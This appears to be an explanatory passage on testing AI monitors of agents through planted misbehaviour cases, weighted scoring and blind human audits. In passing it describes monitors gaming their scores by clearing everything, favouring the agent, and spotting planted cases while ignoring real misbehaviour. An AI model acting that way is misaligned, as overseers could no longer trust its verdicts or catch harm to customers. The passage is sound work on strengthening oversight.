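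A score during training can give an AI monitor the incentive that money gives a person. If 1% of its training runs are bad and every correct verdict counts equally, a monitor that clears everything scores 99%. Weighting the verdicts as in the table stops that strategy from scoring well. The method also addresses favouritism to some extent, because a monitor that protects the agent loses marks on every planted case, whatever its reasons.

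Planting cases works only if the monitor can't tell which ones the company planted. In Rahman's setting, the worker could ruin the scheme by tipping off the monitor. With AI agents this could happen by accident if the secret instruction stayed in the trajectory that the monitor reads, so the company would have to remove it. Staged misbehaviour may also look clumsier than real misbehaviour, so a monitor could score well on planted cases while missing, or choosing to ignore, real ones. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody at the company thought of, which might not include, for example, a migration that leaves invoicing switched off. The company also has to stage the damage on a test copy to avoid exposing real customer data.

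Human audits can find problems that nobody planned for. The engineer could review the evidence from a few runs that the monitor cleared, without seeing its verdict, and then compare her conclusions with it. She should include some runs on which several monitors disagreed, since at least one must be wrong, and some on which they all agreed, since agreement hid many errors in the VeriHarness tests.

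This can be worthwhile even if she is worse than the monitor. If she misses half of all bad runs and the monitor misses 10%, but their misses are independent, the two together would miss 5% of the bad runs they both read. That is slightly better than adding a second AI that also misses 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the monitor's. Her advantage disappears if she reads the monitor's verdict first and tends to follow it, as the raters did in the study by Shi and colleagues.

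The company can test the reviewer who audits the monitor in the same way it tests the monitor. If it slips a planted run into her queue every week and she misses most of them, it can tell without another reviewer checking her work that her audits are weak evidence of how well the monitor works.
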